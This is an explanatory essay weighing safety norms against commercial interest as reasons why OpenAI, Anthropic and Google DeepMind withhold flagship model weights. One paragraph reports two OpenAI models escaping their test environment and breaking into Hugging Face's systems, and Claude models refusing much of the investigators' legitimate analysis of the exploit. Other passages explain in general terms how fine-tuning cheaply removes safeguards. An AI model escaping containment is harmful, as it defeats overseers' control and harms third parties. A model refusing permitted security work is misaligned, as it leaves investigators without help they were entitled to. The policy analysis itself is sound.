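# Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind withhold model weights: shared norm or commercial interest

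## What it means to withhold model weights, and two ways to explain it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop some of the most capable AI models in the world, the ones behind the assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three let the public use these models, but none lets the public download its best. When a customer sends a question, computers belonging to the company or one of its partners work out a reply. The customer receives only that reply, not the weights that make up the model. Observers disagree about why the companies withhold the weights. The companies may think it wrong for a developer to publish something so powerful, they may be guarding a valuable asset from rivals, or their reasons may be a mixture of the two.

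Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yet anyone who obtains the files containing its weights can run the model without paying to train it.

### What a download allows

Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through a provider's servers. The provider can monitor their requests, refuse some of them, close their accounts, and change or retire the model. Someone who holds the weights doesn't need the provider's permission. They can run the model on their own machines, so that sensitive records never go to a third party. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own purposes, such as legal drafting or a minority language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning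 can also undo the model's safety training, and someone with the weights can delete the code that blocks harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues add that an attacker can search an open-weight model for flaws and then try them on a similar closed model, where the provider's monitoring would have made the search harder.

A case from July 2026 illustrates the difference. Two OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Brookings, in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators first asked Claude models to help reconstruct the attack. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an exploit from launching one. The investigators then made progress with a compressed version of GLM-5.2,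 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Brookings uses the case to argue for open models, and it does support that argument, but it also shows that such a model will help anyone who runs it take an exploit apart.

Publishing weights is also permanent. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The provider of a closed model can fix a dangerous flaw for every user at once, while a developer that has published its weights can only release a corrected version and hope people adopt it.

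Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. At the second, they can use it only through a dedicated application or interface, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, the developer offers an API, a channel through which customers' own software can send requests, so that they can build the model into their products. Anthropic offered Claude 4 this way. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model without receiving its weights, as OpenAI allowed with GPT-5. The developer releases the weights only at the fifth level, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. The last two levels add the training data and code, with some restrictions on use at the sixth and none at the seventh.

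People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most of them aren't. Meta, for example, publishes the Llama weights under a restrictive license and doesn't release the training code. The dispute over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is only about whether people can have the weight files themselves, rather than just access to the models through a server. A company can offer low prices and fine-tuning to everyone and still withhold the weights.

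A company that withholds its weights has to guard them, because they are attractive to thieves, from amateur hackers to governments. A thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model as easily as from a published one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the best-resourced attackers. Heavy spending on security doesn't show why a company withholds its weights, since it would want good security whether it feared misuse or imitation.

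### Practice in December 2026

As of early December 2026, all three companies withhold the weights of their flagship models, the most capable ones they offer to the public. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and called it its most capable model to date. Wu (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that business customers in a "trusted access" program would get the model first, and that API customers and paid ChatGPT subscribers would get it within days. API customers pay $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $50 per million received, and OpenAI restricts access to some of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities more strictly. OpenAI later released GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of Astra's price per token. Google DeepMind also withholds the weights of its flagship Gemini models, and Brookings places Anthropic's Claude models at the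 closed end of the range of openness.

Two of the companies also publish the weights of some weaker models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss family in August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). Google DeepMind offers Gemma, a family of "lightweight" models built from the same technology as Gemini, according to its *Gemma* page. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma had passed a billion downloads by August 2026. At the start of December, Razzaq (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* that the family had gained a model that predicts how cells respond to drugs. Anthropic has released no open-weight version of Claude. Any explanation therefore has to account for why OpenAI and Google release the weights of some models but not others, while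 Anthropic withholds the weights of every Claude model.

### Rules and calculations

Political scientists have terms for both broad kinds of explanation, and one is the logic of appropriateness. *The logic of appropriateness* (Olsen and March, 2004) describes people as following rules they see as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate, and as trying to meet the obligations of their role or group. They work out what situation they are in and what their position in it is, then do what someone in that position ought to do. An executive at an AI company might ask what a responsible developer does with a model this powerful, and could answer without estimating the effect on sales.

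The alternative is the logic of consequences, in which people compare their options by likely results, judge those results against goals they already have, and assume that everyone else is doing the same. The logic of competitive advantage is one form of it, in which the goal is a stronger position against rivals. Under this logic, the same executive would want to know how many subscribers the company would lose if anyone could run the model at home, and how soon other developers would catch up.

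The two explanations do not divide neatly into safety and profit. A company that withholds a model because it estimates that publishing it would help somebody build a biological weapon is reasoning from consequences, even though its market position plays no part in the decision. It moves to the logic of appropriateness only when it stops making the estimate afresh and treats "we do not publish models like this" as part of being a serious developer. Whether a company follows a rule or a calculation is a separate question from who benefits from it.

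March and Olsen thought that people can combine the two logics. On one reading, people calculate when the payoffs are clearer than the duties, and follow the rule when the duties are clearer. On another, people enter an arrangement because it benefits them, grow used to it, come to regard it as the proper way to behave, and then pass it on to newcomers as a rule. If that happened at an AI company, its founders and its recent recruits could sincerely give different accounts of the same policy.

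### What makes a practice a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give the usual definition of a norm, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", and stress that norms carry a sense of "oughtness". Other rules may tell people what is customary or efficient, but a norm carries a moral judgment that members of a community share, so a rule that one company sets for itself is not yet a norm.

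Nobody can observe an assessment directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for indirect evidence of it. People who break a norm meet disapproval and often try to justify themselves, while people who keep it may earn praise. When the United States explained at length why it had to go on using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognized an emerging norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that this method doesn't work once a community has thoroughly absorbed a norm, because keeping it then provokes no reaction. If nobody in the industry remarks on a closed flagship model, the silence could mean that the norm is very strong or that there isn't one, so a breach would be more informative than any amount of compliance.

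The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri sets out a more exacting test in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014). In her account, a social norm rests on two beliefs and a preference. People believe that enough others in their group follow the rule (an empirical expectation), and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). They prefer to follow the rule on condition that both beliefs hold, so their behavior should change if they lose those beliefs.

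The condition distinguishes social norms from conventions and moral norms. Expecting others to do the same is enough reason to follow a convention, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate. A moral norm applies regardless of what others do. Bicchieri observes that "nobody else pays" is a tolerable excuse for not paying one's dues, but a soldier can't excuse an atrocity by saying that the rest of the unit joined in.

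She also uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why groups need social norms. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. A norm of cooperation changes the value of the outcomes, mainly because a player who defects against a cooperator can now expect punishment. The table ranks the outcomes for one player.

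| What happens | Without a norm | With a norm of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Second best | Best |
| Both defect | Third | Second best |
| This player defects, the other cooperates | Best | Third |
| This player cooperates, the other defects | Worst | Worst |

Without the norm, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The norm makes it better for each player to match the other's choice, so two outcomes are stable, one where both keep the norm and one where neither does.

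On Bicchieri's account, social norms develop where private and group interests conflict, or at least might. Publishing a flagship model's weights might be such a case, if it won a company admirers and customers while exposing everyone to misuse. But if withholding the weights is in each company's own interest anyway, no company is tempted to publish them, and all of them would withhold their weights even without a norm.

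Applying these ideas to companies takes some care, because Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states and Bicchieri about individuals. A company has beliefs only in the sense that the people who run it do, and those people may misjudge one another. Bicchieri describes groups that keep obeying a rule most members privately dislike, because each member mistakes the others' obedience for approval. In principle, executives at all three companies could favor more openness and keep quiet about it.

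### Four things that look alike from outside

Three companies that all keep their weights on their own servers look the same from outside, whatever their reasons. At least four things could lead them all to do this.

A shared norm is the most demanding of them. The club member in Bicchieri's example pays dues because the other members pay and would think badly of anyone who did not. If the others stopped paying and no longer minded whether anyone else paid, this member would stop paying too.

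A private conviction doesn't depend on what others do. A devout man may see his skullcap as a sign of a compact with God, and he would keep wearing it in a town where nobody else wore one. Similarly, a developer with a private conviction against publishing its weights would withhold them even if every rival had published theirs, and it might not care whether rivals approved.

A habit can be nearly universal even if nobody expects it of anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Millions of people do it, but hardly any of them do it because of what other people do or think. Similarly, a company that has always sold access through an API may release its next model the same way out of habit, because its contracts and engineering are already set up for it and nobody reconsiders the decision.

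Shopkeepers on a street lock their doors at night out of parallel self-interest. Each has stock to protect and would lock up whatever the others did. The others might think a shopkeeper who left the door open was foolish, but they would hardly feel let down. A shopkeeper who had sold everything and was moving out might not bother to lock up. Behavior of this kind depends on each person's own incentives and should change when those incentives do.

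The two explanations can overlap, and the three companies may have different reasons. One might withhold weights out of conviction, another to protect its revenue, and a third out of habit.

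## The case that a safety norm explains closed weights

According to the safety explanation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind withhold the weights of their best models because their leaders think it is wrong to publish something that could do great harm. The reasoning has five steps.

1. A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back.
2. Anyone who has the weights can train away the model's safeguards at little cost.
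3. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model, or cut them off.
4. Some of the model's abilities help attackers more than defenders.
5. A responsible developer therefore keeps the weights of dangerous models to itself.

A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back, prevent users from removing the safeguards, or oversee how the model is used. This is true even of harmless models, so these are reasons to withhold a model only if it can do serious damage. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about attackers and defenders.

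### The technical premises

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. A developer unsure how dangerous its model is can therefore wait, though waiting forgoes whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

Developers are often unsure whether a model is safe. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang reports that in the same month, Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic still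 offered the model to the public, but through servers where it could tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, which it could not have done with downloaded copies.

Safeguards are cheap to remove because developers usually add them by fine-tuning, which earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes as putting a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. In one experiment reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A developer therefore learns little from its own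 safety tests about the altered copies that will circulate after release.

Newer techniques weaken this premise somewhat. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for a wrongdoer to recover. O'Brien and colleagues found that such filtering makes an open-weight model's safeguards more resistant to tampering. Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though it may remove some useful abilities. The largest models are also somewhat harder to misuse because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues note. If a company published the weights of its flagship model, well-resourced groups would be better placed to misuse them than lone amateurs.

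The loss of oversight is harder to dispute. Once the weights are public, the developer can't trace misuse to its source, so it may never learn that its model was involved. Closed models are vulnerable too. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers used a provider's own fine-tuning service to strip the protections from its closed model. But the provider can detect such an attempt and revoke access.

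Tse and colleagues' framework is joint work by the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.ai, whose open-weight model helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in. Z.ai publishes weights itself and has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the dangers of doing so. Its agreement that release is irreversible, that safeguards can be removed and that developers can't monitor their models afterward is therefore better evidence than the same claims from a closed developer. The framework recommends more cautious danger thresholds for models that a developer means to publish, but it doesn't conclude that capable models should stay closed.

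The claim about attackers and defenders is the most contested. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against every one. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned toward thinking attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term. Yet defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. Bengio and colleagues describe Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. They treat the overall balance as an open question. For biology, they cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. One study is weak support for such an important premise, although there are also general reasons to expect biological defense to be slow.

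### What the companies have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out those reasons in a post on Anthropic's website in July 2026. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. He wrote that it would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

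Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The post's main worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and Amodei thought publishing weights made no difference to that danger. A secondary worry was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning they would not reliably do what their developers intended. Amodei thought open weights might be riskier in these cases because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights.

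Amodei feared that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponize a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the US program to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. If this is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day favors the attackers, even if there are far more defenders. Amodei presented this as a worry to test, and the post called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei wanted the results to settle whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it.

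Amodei's post is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own weights than it may seem. He wrote about what governments should do about AI developers in general, and did not explain why Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of any version of Claude. His denial is about a ban, and an executive could sincerely oppose banning rivals' open models and still keep Claude closed for commercial reasons. The post does publicly commit Anthropic to the view that open-weight models are good for everyone if they aren't dangerous, which makes it harder to explain why the company withholds the weights of its weaker models too.

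OpenAI's best-known statement, in its 2018 Charter, is older and vaguer. OpenAI promised to provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its AI research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Co-founder Ilya Sutskever had privately predicted a retreat from openness in an email two years earlier. The date matters because OpenAI had no chatbot or API business to protect in 2018. But the passage is about research publications in general and doesn't mention weights, and it is a forecast, which commits OpenAI to very little. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources" for its mission, so it was already thinking about money.

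OpenAI's more recent statements emphasize access more. In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled that the company had once been nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and called this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. He said the episode led OpenAI to iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger models so that society can adapt to each. He wrote that OpenAI would still err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax constraints as evidence came in. Selling access through an API fits this approach, but so would publishing each model's weights after a delay, and Altman gave no reason for preferring either.

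Google has made the safety case for its release decisions more directly. When it published the first Gemma models in February 2024, Anne Bertucio of Google and Helen King of Google DeepMind wrote in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) that Google releases a model only if it expects substantial benefits and considers the danger of misuse small or manageable. Google had held Gemma to a higher bar than its closed models because fewer mitigations exist for open ones. It tested Gemma for cybersecurity, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind added in Gemma's technical report that people were still discovering new uses and misuses of open weights.

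Demis Hassabis has argued along the same lines. He co-founded DeepMind and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). In an early 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he strongly supported open science but had yet to hear a compelling answer from advocates of open source on how to stop bad actors from repurposing general-purpose systems. That August, in the podcast episode *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024), he compared open release to a one-way door and suggested that developers might publish only models about a year behind the frontier. By July 2026, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed something close to Amodei's position, a standards body that would review frontier models, open or closed, up to 30 days before release and exempt weaker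 models.

Other statements by Hassabis fit the safety explanation less well. In the 2024 interview, he did not consider the systems of the day dangerous, though he thought they might become so in a few years. In October 2026 he still thought that AI systems were not powerful enough to cause major damage, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), but he warned that bigger incidents could arrive within a year or two. On that view, the harm Gemini could do today doesn't explain why Google withholds its weights. Google could answer that published weights would still be in circulation in two years, when people may have learned to do more with them. That is a reasonable precaution, but it would also apply to Gemma to some degree.

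### How a belief could govern a company

An executive's belief matters here only if it affects what the company does, which it could do through hiring. Researchers who think it reckless to publish a powerful model's weights will prefer an employer that doesn't, while committed advocates of open weights will probably apply elsewhere. After some years, the company may employ hardly anyone who would propose publishing the weights of its flagship model.

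Founders' statements about their purpose affect who applies to work for them. Hassabis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that DeepMind's founders had been thinking about the consequences of powerful AI since before they started the company in 2010, and that a shared concern with responsibility was one reason they joined Google in 2014. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Staff who took a job because of such promises have grounds to object if managers seem to break them, and managers have reason to listen because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace.

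Internal procedures can give these employees a formal say. Hassabis mentioned safety councils at Google DeepMind chaired by people such as Shane Legg, another founder. Google also reviewed Gemma under its AI Principles before releasing it. Anyone who wanted to publish Gemini's weights would presumably have to persuade similar people.

Professional identity may lead people to withhold weights even when nobody would object to a release. Hassabis wanted the field to leave behind Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" attitude and described Google's approach as "bold and responsible". People who see themselves this way may regard withholding a flagship model's weights as part of their job, much as March and Olsen describe people following the rules of a role. New employees would then learn the practice, and it could continue even after the risk estimate that first justified it had changed.

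Commercial motives could also lead staff to oppose releasing weights. Employees who own shares have a financial reason not to give away the company's main asset, and they may sincerely believe their reluctance comes from a sense of responsibility. Staff opposition to publishing a flagship model's weights would therefore be much better evidence for the safety explanation if publishing them would have made the company money.

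### Weaker models

The safety argument applies to dangerous models, so it doesn't by itself explain why a company would withhold a weak one. Supporters of restriction generally accept this. Toh and Jain want to keep frontier weights off the internet, but they think the benefits of openness outweigh the risks for low-capability systems, because even a copy without safeguards can do only limited harm. Google's practice largely fits this view, since it publishes Gemma while keeping Gemini closed. It has also relaxed Gemma's terms. In 2024 developers had to agree to avoid harmful uses, but with *Gemma 4* (2026) Google adopted Apache 2.0, a standard permissive license. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss fits too. But the safety argument doesn't easily explain why Anthropic has published no Claude model of any size.

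One reply is that developers cannot reliably tell which models are weak. People can fine-tune a published model, connect it to other software or combine it with other models, and the result may be able to do things the original could not. This is a good reason for caution with a model slightly below the frontier, but a much less convincing one for a small model several generations old, which outsiders have had years to probe through an API.

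A better reply is that publishing a small Claude might help attackers get past the safeguards of a large one, since they can look for flaws in an open-weight model and then try them on a similar closed one. Anthropic would then have a safety reason to withhold even harmless models. But Google built Gemma from the same technology as Gemini and published it, so it evidently considers this risk acceptable. Amodei did not mention the risk in the July post.

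A company might also prefer a simple rule to debating each model separately. If Anthropic never publishes weights, nobody there has to decide which models are weak enough to release, and no product team can press for an exception. The rule also saves the expense of testing models to the higher standard that open release requires. These are sensible reasons for a blanket policy, but saving money and effort is a different motive from preventing harm, so this account of Anthropic's practice departs somewhat from the safety explanation.

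### Models that rivals already match

A different objection, which applies to flagships too, is that withholding a model prevents little harm if a would-be attacker can already download a similar one from another developer. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies.

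Releasing a closed model's weights may add little to the risk that open-weight models already pose. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The gap can be narrower on particular tasks. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of biology and its ability to troubleshoot experiments. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. On that measure, withholding the closed model's weights denied people very little capability that open-weight models didn't already offer. However, the comparison is more than a year old, and one test can't rule out larger differences elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that releasing gpt-oss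 could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

No company can prevent harm from open weights by itself. Özcan and colleagues observe that one developer can freely publish, with minimal testing, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. A developer that withholds its weights for safety may therefore only delay the harm until a rival catches up.

Delay can still be useful. If a flagship model is eight months ahead of the best open model, withholding its weights gives defenders eight months to patch software or prepare countermeasures before attackers can run something similar without supervision. This helps most against threats that defenders can counter quickly. In biology, where Amodei expects defense to take years, a delay of a few months would help much less, unless every other capable developer also withheld its weights.

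Small increases in risk also add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by a tenth of a percentage point. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but together they have raised the chance by a full point. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. This is a sound objection to relying on marginal risk alone. It also gives developers a reason to want a shared rule, since restraint by one of the ten would remove only a tenth of the added risk.

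The companies' own statements do not reject the comparison altogether, though someone with a firm moral conviction could, as the soldier in Bicchieri's example cannot excuse an atrocity by pointing to the rest of the unit. Google weighs the benefits of a release against its risks, Amodei wants test results to decide, and Hassabis's suggestion of a one-year lag makes sense largely because a model that far behind adds little to what people can already get. This reasoning justifies withholding a model's weights for roughly as long as the model stays ahead of open ones, but it gives no obvious reason to keep withholding an early Claude model that open-weight rivals overtook long ago.

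## The case that commercial advantage explains closed weights

The commercial explanation is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind withhold the weights of their best models because publishing them would cost more than it brought in. A company reasoning this way would withhold a model that earned enough money even if it were harmless, and might publish a risky one that helped it sell something else.

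### What a company loses by publishing

The most obvious loss from releasing weights is income. A developer pays once to train a model, then a much smaller sum each time the model answers a customer. To recover what it spent on training, it has to charge more than each answer costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the registration document for the company's planned stock-market listing, put Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large needs customers to keep paying for access.

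If a developer published its model's weights, any cloud provider could sell access to the same model without having to recover the cost of training it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million tokens cost $2 to process and the developer charges $10. A cloud provider could charge $3 and still make money. The developer would have to cut its price to about the same level, which would leave it little to spend on the next model.

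Actual price differences are of a similar size. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers which found that open-weight models cost customers 70 to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one customer, Mill chief executive Matt Rogers, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". He thought some open models were just as good.

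Investment analysts at PitchBook were less worried. *Anthropic* (2026) argues that the company's real protection is Claude Code, its programming tool, which customers have built so deeply into their software development that it would stay in place even if the model were swapped. Open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek may do nearly as well on tests, but they don't come with those integrations or the customer support. This argument is fair for rivals' models but less reassuring for Claude's own weights. If a cloud provider ran a copy of Claude, it would offer the model customers had already tested and adapted their software to, so customers could switch with much less trouble.

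A developer could try to protect its sales by publishing the weights under a license that forbids others from selling access. Several open-weight licenses contain commercial limits. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) lists one from Alibaba that was free only for companies with fewer than 100 million users. But a developer can enforce such terms only after somebody breaks them, and Foster considers them a fairly weak form of control. The developer would have to discover which model a competitor was running and then sue, possibly in another country.

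Publishing the weights also reveals how large a model is and how its parts fit together, though not the training data or method. Rivals could see which design choices had worked without paying for the experiments that failed. They could also estimate what the model costs to run, and therefore how far the developer could cut its prices.

Releasing the weights would also make the model easier for rivals to imitate. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic argues that distillation on an industrial scale lets rivals reproduce a leading model's abilities with much less computing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. OpenAI has also warned against it, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Rivals can already distill a closed model by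 sending it large numbers of questions, but the provider can charge for each one, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. With the weights, a rival could generate as many answers as its computers allowed, or skip distillation and build directly on the model.

Some developers of open-weight models share this worry. Foster's list of licenses includes several open-weight models whose developers tried to stop others from training on the models' outputs, or required any model trained that way to carry the same license. They let people use and alter their models but still tried to limit how much competitors could learn from them.

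Finally, a company that publishes the weights of its best model gives up some of its lead. That lead is worth more than the sales it brings this year, because investors fund the company they expect to win, and the company spends that money on staying ahead. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the two companies' race to list their shares as a contest for the chips, data centers and talent needed to build models. PitchBook estimates that an advantage on standard tests has a half-life of six to twelve months, so a company has little time to profit from its lead and good reason not to shorten it by publishing its weights.

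Users also help a company keep its lead. Ryan Lowe, who worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI, told Fortune that feedback from ChatGPT users had helped refine the model. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe...'*, called this a "data flywheel", because a popular model brings in data that improves the next one. People running a downloaded copy on their own machines would not supply this data. AI models also now do much of the research behind their successors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can speed up development this way. If that is right, publishing Claude's weights would give those rivals a capable research assistant as well as a product to sell.

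### What a company gains by publishing

Some companies can expect to make money from a free model because they sell a complement, a product that becomes more valuable when people have the model. Chips are the clearest case, since anyone who downloads a large model needs hardware to run it, and Nvidia sells that hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July 2026 open letter that urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, which suggests that OpenAI and Google supported the letter despite keeping their flagship models closed. But the letter was about government restrictions and didn't commit its supporters to publishing a model.

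Cloud companies are in a similar position. Amazon rents out computers on which customers can run models from many developers, including DeepSeek and Meta. Foster calls this an "open platform". Amazon earns money from the computing whichever model the customer picks, so it doesn't need any particular one to succeed.

Openness can also attract developers who later become paying customers. Foster compares small or outdated open models to the "freemium" versions of digital products, which are free to use but lead some people to pay for the full version. Google did something similar with TensorFlow, its free software for building AI systems. TensorFlow worked especially well with Google's own AI chips, which it rents out through its cloud service. Gemma could help Google in the same way if people who start with the free model go on to pay for Gemini or Google's cloud service.

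A free model can hurt competitors too, by lowering the price anyone can charge for a model of similar quality. This matters most to companies that sell nothing else. Altman suggested in a 2022 email that OpenAI could discourage rivals by releasing a model openly. An open release may also earn a company goodwill from researchers who prefer to work where they can share what they build, or from governments that want domestic alternatives to foreign models.

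Foster calls these motives "strategic market openness", meaning that a company publishes valuable parts of its technology when doing so serves its wider goals. OpenAI's business goal is to have the leading model, while Meta may use a model to improve its social networks. Foster therefore expects openness to last, since companies like Meta will keep having reasons to give models away.

The account is useful for sorting companies, but it doesn't really test their motives. Foster drew on existing studies and technical audits, and did not examine how any company reached its decision. The definition of strategic market openness is also so broad that it covers non-commercial goals. It can therefore include BLOOM, a model built by a large scientific collaboration, and Falcon, from a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates. If a release counts as strategic whether or not it makes money,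 hardly any release could count against the theory. The narrower claim, that companies publish models when they profit from doing so, is easier to test.

### A worked example

That claim can be written as a simple rule. A company withholds a model's weights when

lost sales + lost lead > complement sales + goodwill.

The table applies the rule to two companies that have built equally capable models. All the numbers are invented, and the units could be millions or billions of dollars.

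| Effect of publishing the weights | Company that sells only models | Company that sells chips or cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | −25 | −3 |
| Lost lead | −15 | −2 |
| Complement sales | +2 | +16 |
| Goodwill | +8 | +4 |
| **Net result** | **−30** | **+15** |

The company that sells only models would lose 40 and gain 10 by publishing its weights, so it keeps them closed, while the chip or cloud company would lose 5 and gain 20, so it publishes. The two models pose the same risk, and neither company had to consider that risk to make its decision.

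The result can change even if the company's values stay the same. Suppose a rival publishes a model just as good as the company's own. Many customers will now leave whatever the company does, and most of its lead has gone. If it would lose only 4 in further sales and 1 in lost lead by publishing, and would still gain 10, it should publish. The commercial explanation therefore predicts that companies will become more open as open rivals catch up, and that they will release weaker models before stronger ones. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss fit the second prediction.

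Anthropic's early models are harder to explain. Hardly anyone would pay for a Claude model from several years ago, so publishing its weights would lose Anthropic few sales. It would also bring in little revenue, because Anthropic has no chips or cloud service to sell alongside it. When the potential loss and gain are both close to zero, a small expense such as legal review or safety testing could be enough to prevent release. The rule explains Anthropic's practice a little better than the safety argument does, but only because it makes no firm prediction when so little is at stake.

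Google has commercial reasons both to release its weights and to withhold them. It sells cloud computing and designs its own AI chips, so it should benefit from open models that increase demand for computing. But Google also sells Gemini itself, and businesses that want it have a reason to become Google Cloud customers. Google would lose that advantage if every cloud provider could offer Gemini. The rule can account for this if both the gain from release and the loss are large, but then no one can say what Google should do without the actual figures.

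The rule also leaves out legal trouble. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. Anthropic suspended access for all customers and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). A company that had published the weights could not have suspended access to them. Being able to switch a model off is valuable to a business that may have to obey such an order, even if its executives think the order is mistaken.

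### Evidence from prices and financial markets

The commercial explanation assumes that open models take business from closed ones. Björkegren cites a study of one online marketplace for models, in which the shares of open and closed models changed with their relative prices and abilities. This is fairly direct evidence that customers treat the two as substitutes. It doesn't show how much money a developer would lose by releasing the weights of its own flagship model, since no company in the study did that.

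In his own study, Björkegren looked for the effects of open and closed releases in the bond market. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had earlier found that interest rates on long-term US government debt fell around major AI model releases, almost all of them closed. Björkegren added more open-weight models, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He measured how bond yields, the returns that investors receive for lending, moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. Because many of these periods overlapped, he used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together.

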